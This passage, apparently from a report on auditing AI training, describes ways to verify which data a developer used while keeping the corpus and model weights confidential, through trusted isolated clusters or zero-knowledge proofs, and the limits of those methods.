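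Confidentiality is another obstacle, since the auditor needs access to the corpus and the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Outside that cluster, the developer would share only hashes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a calculation without seeing the private data behind it. Provenance records would establish which datasets the developer could use, and the proofs would show which batches and updates it used. That work covers fine-tuning, whereas most hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining. A developer also has to make these commitments before training starts, so the commitments can't repair the records of existing models.
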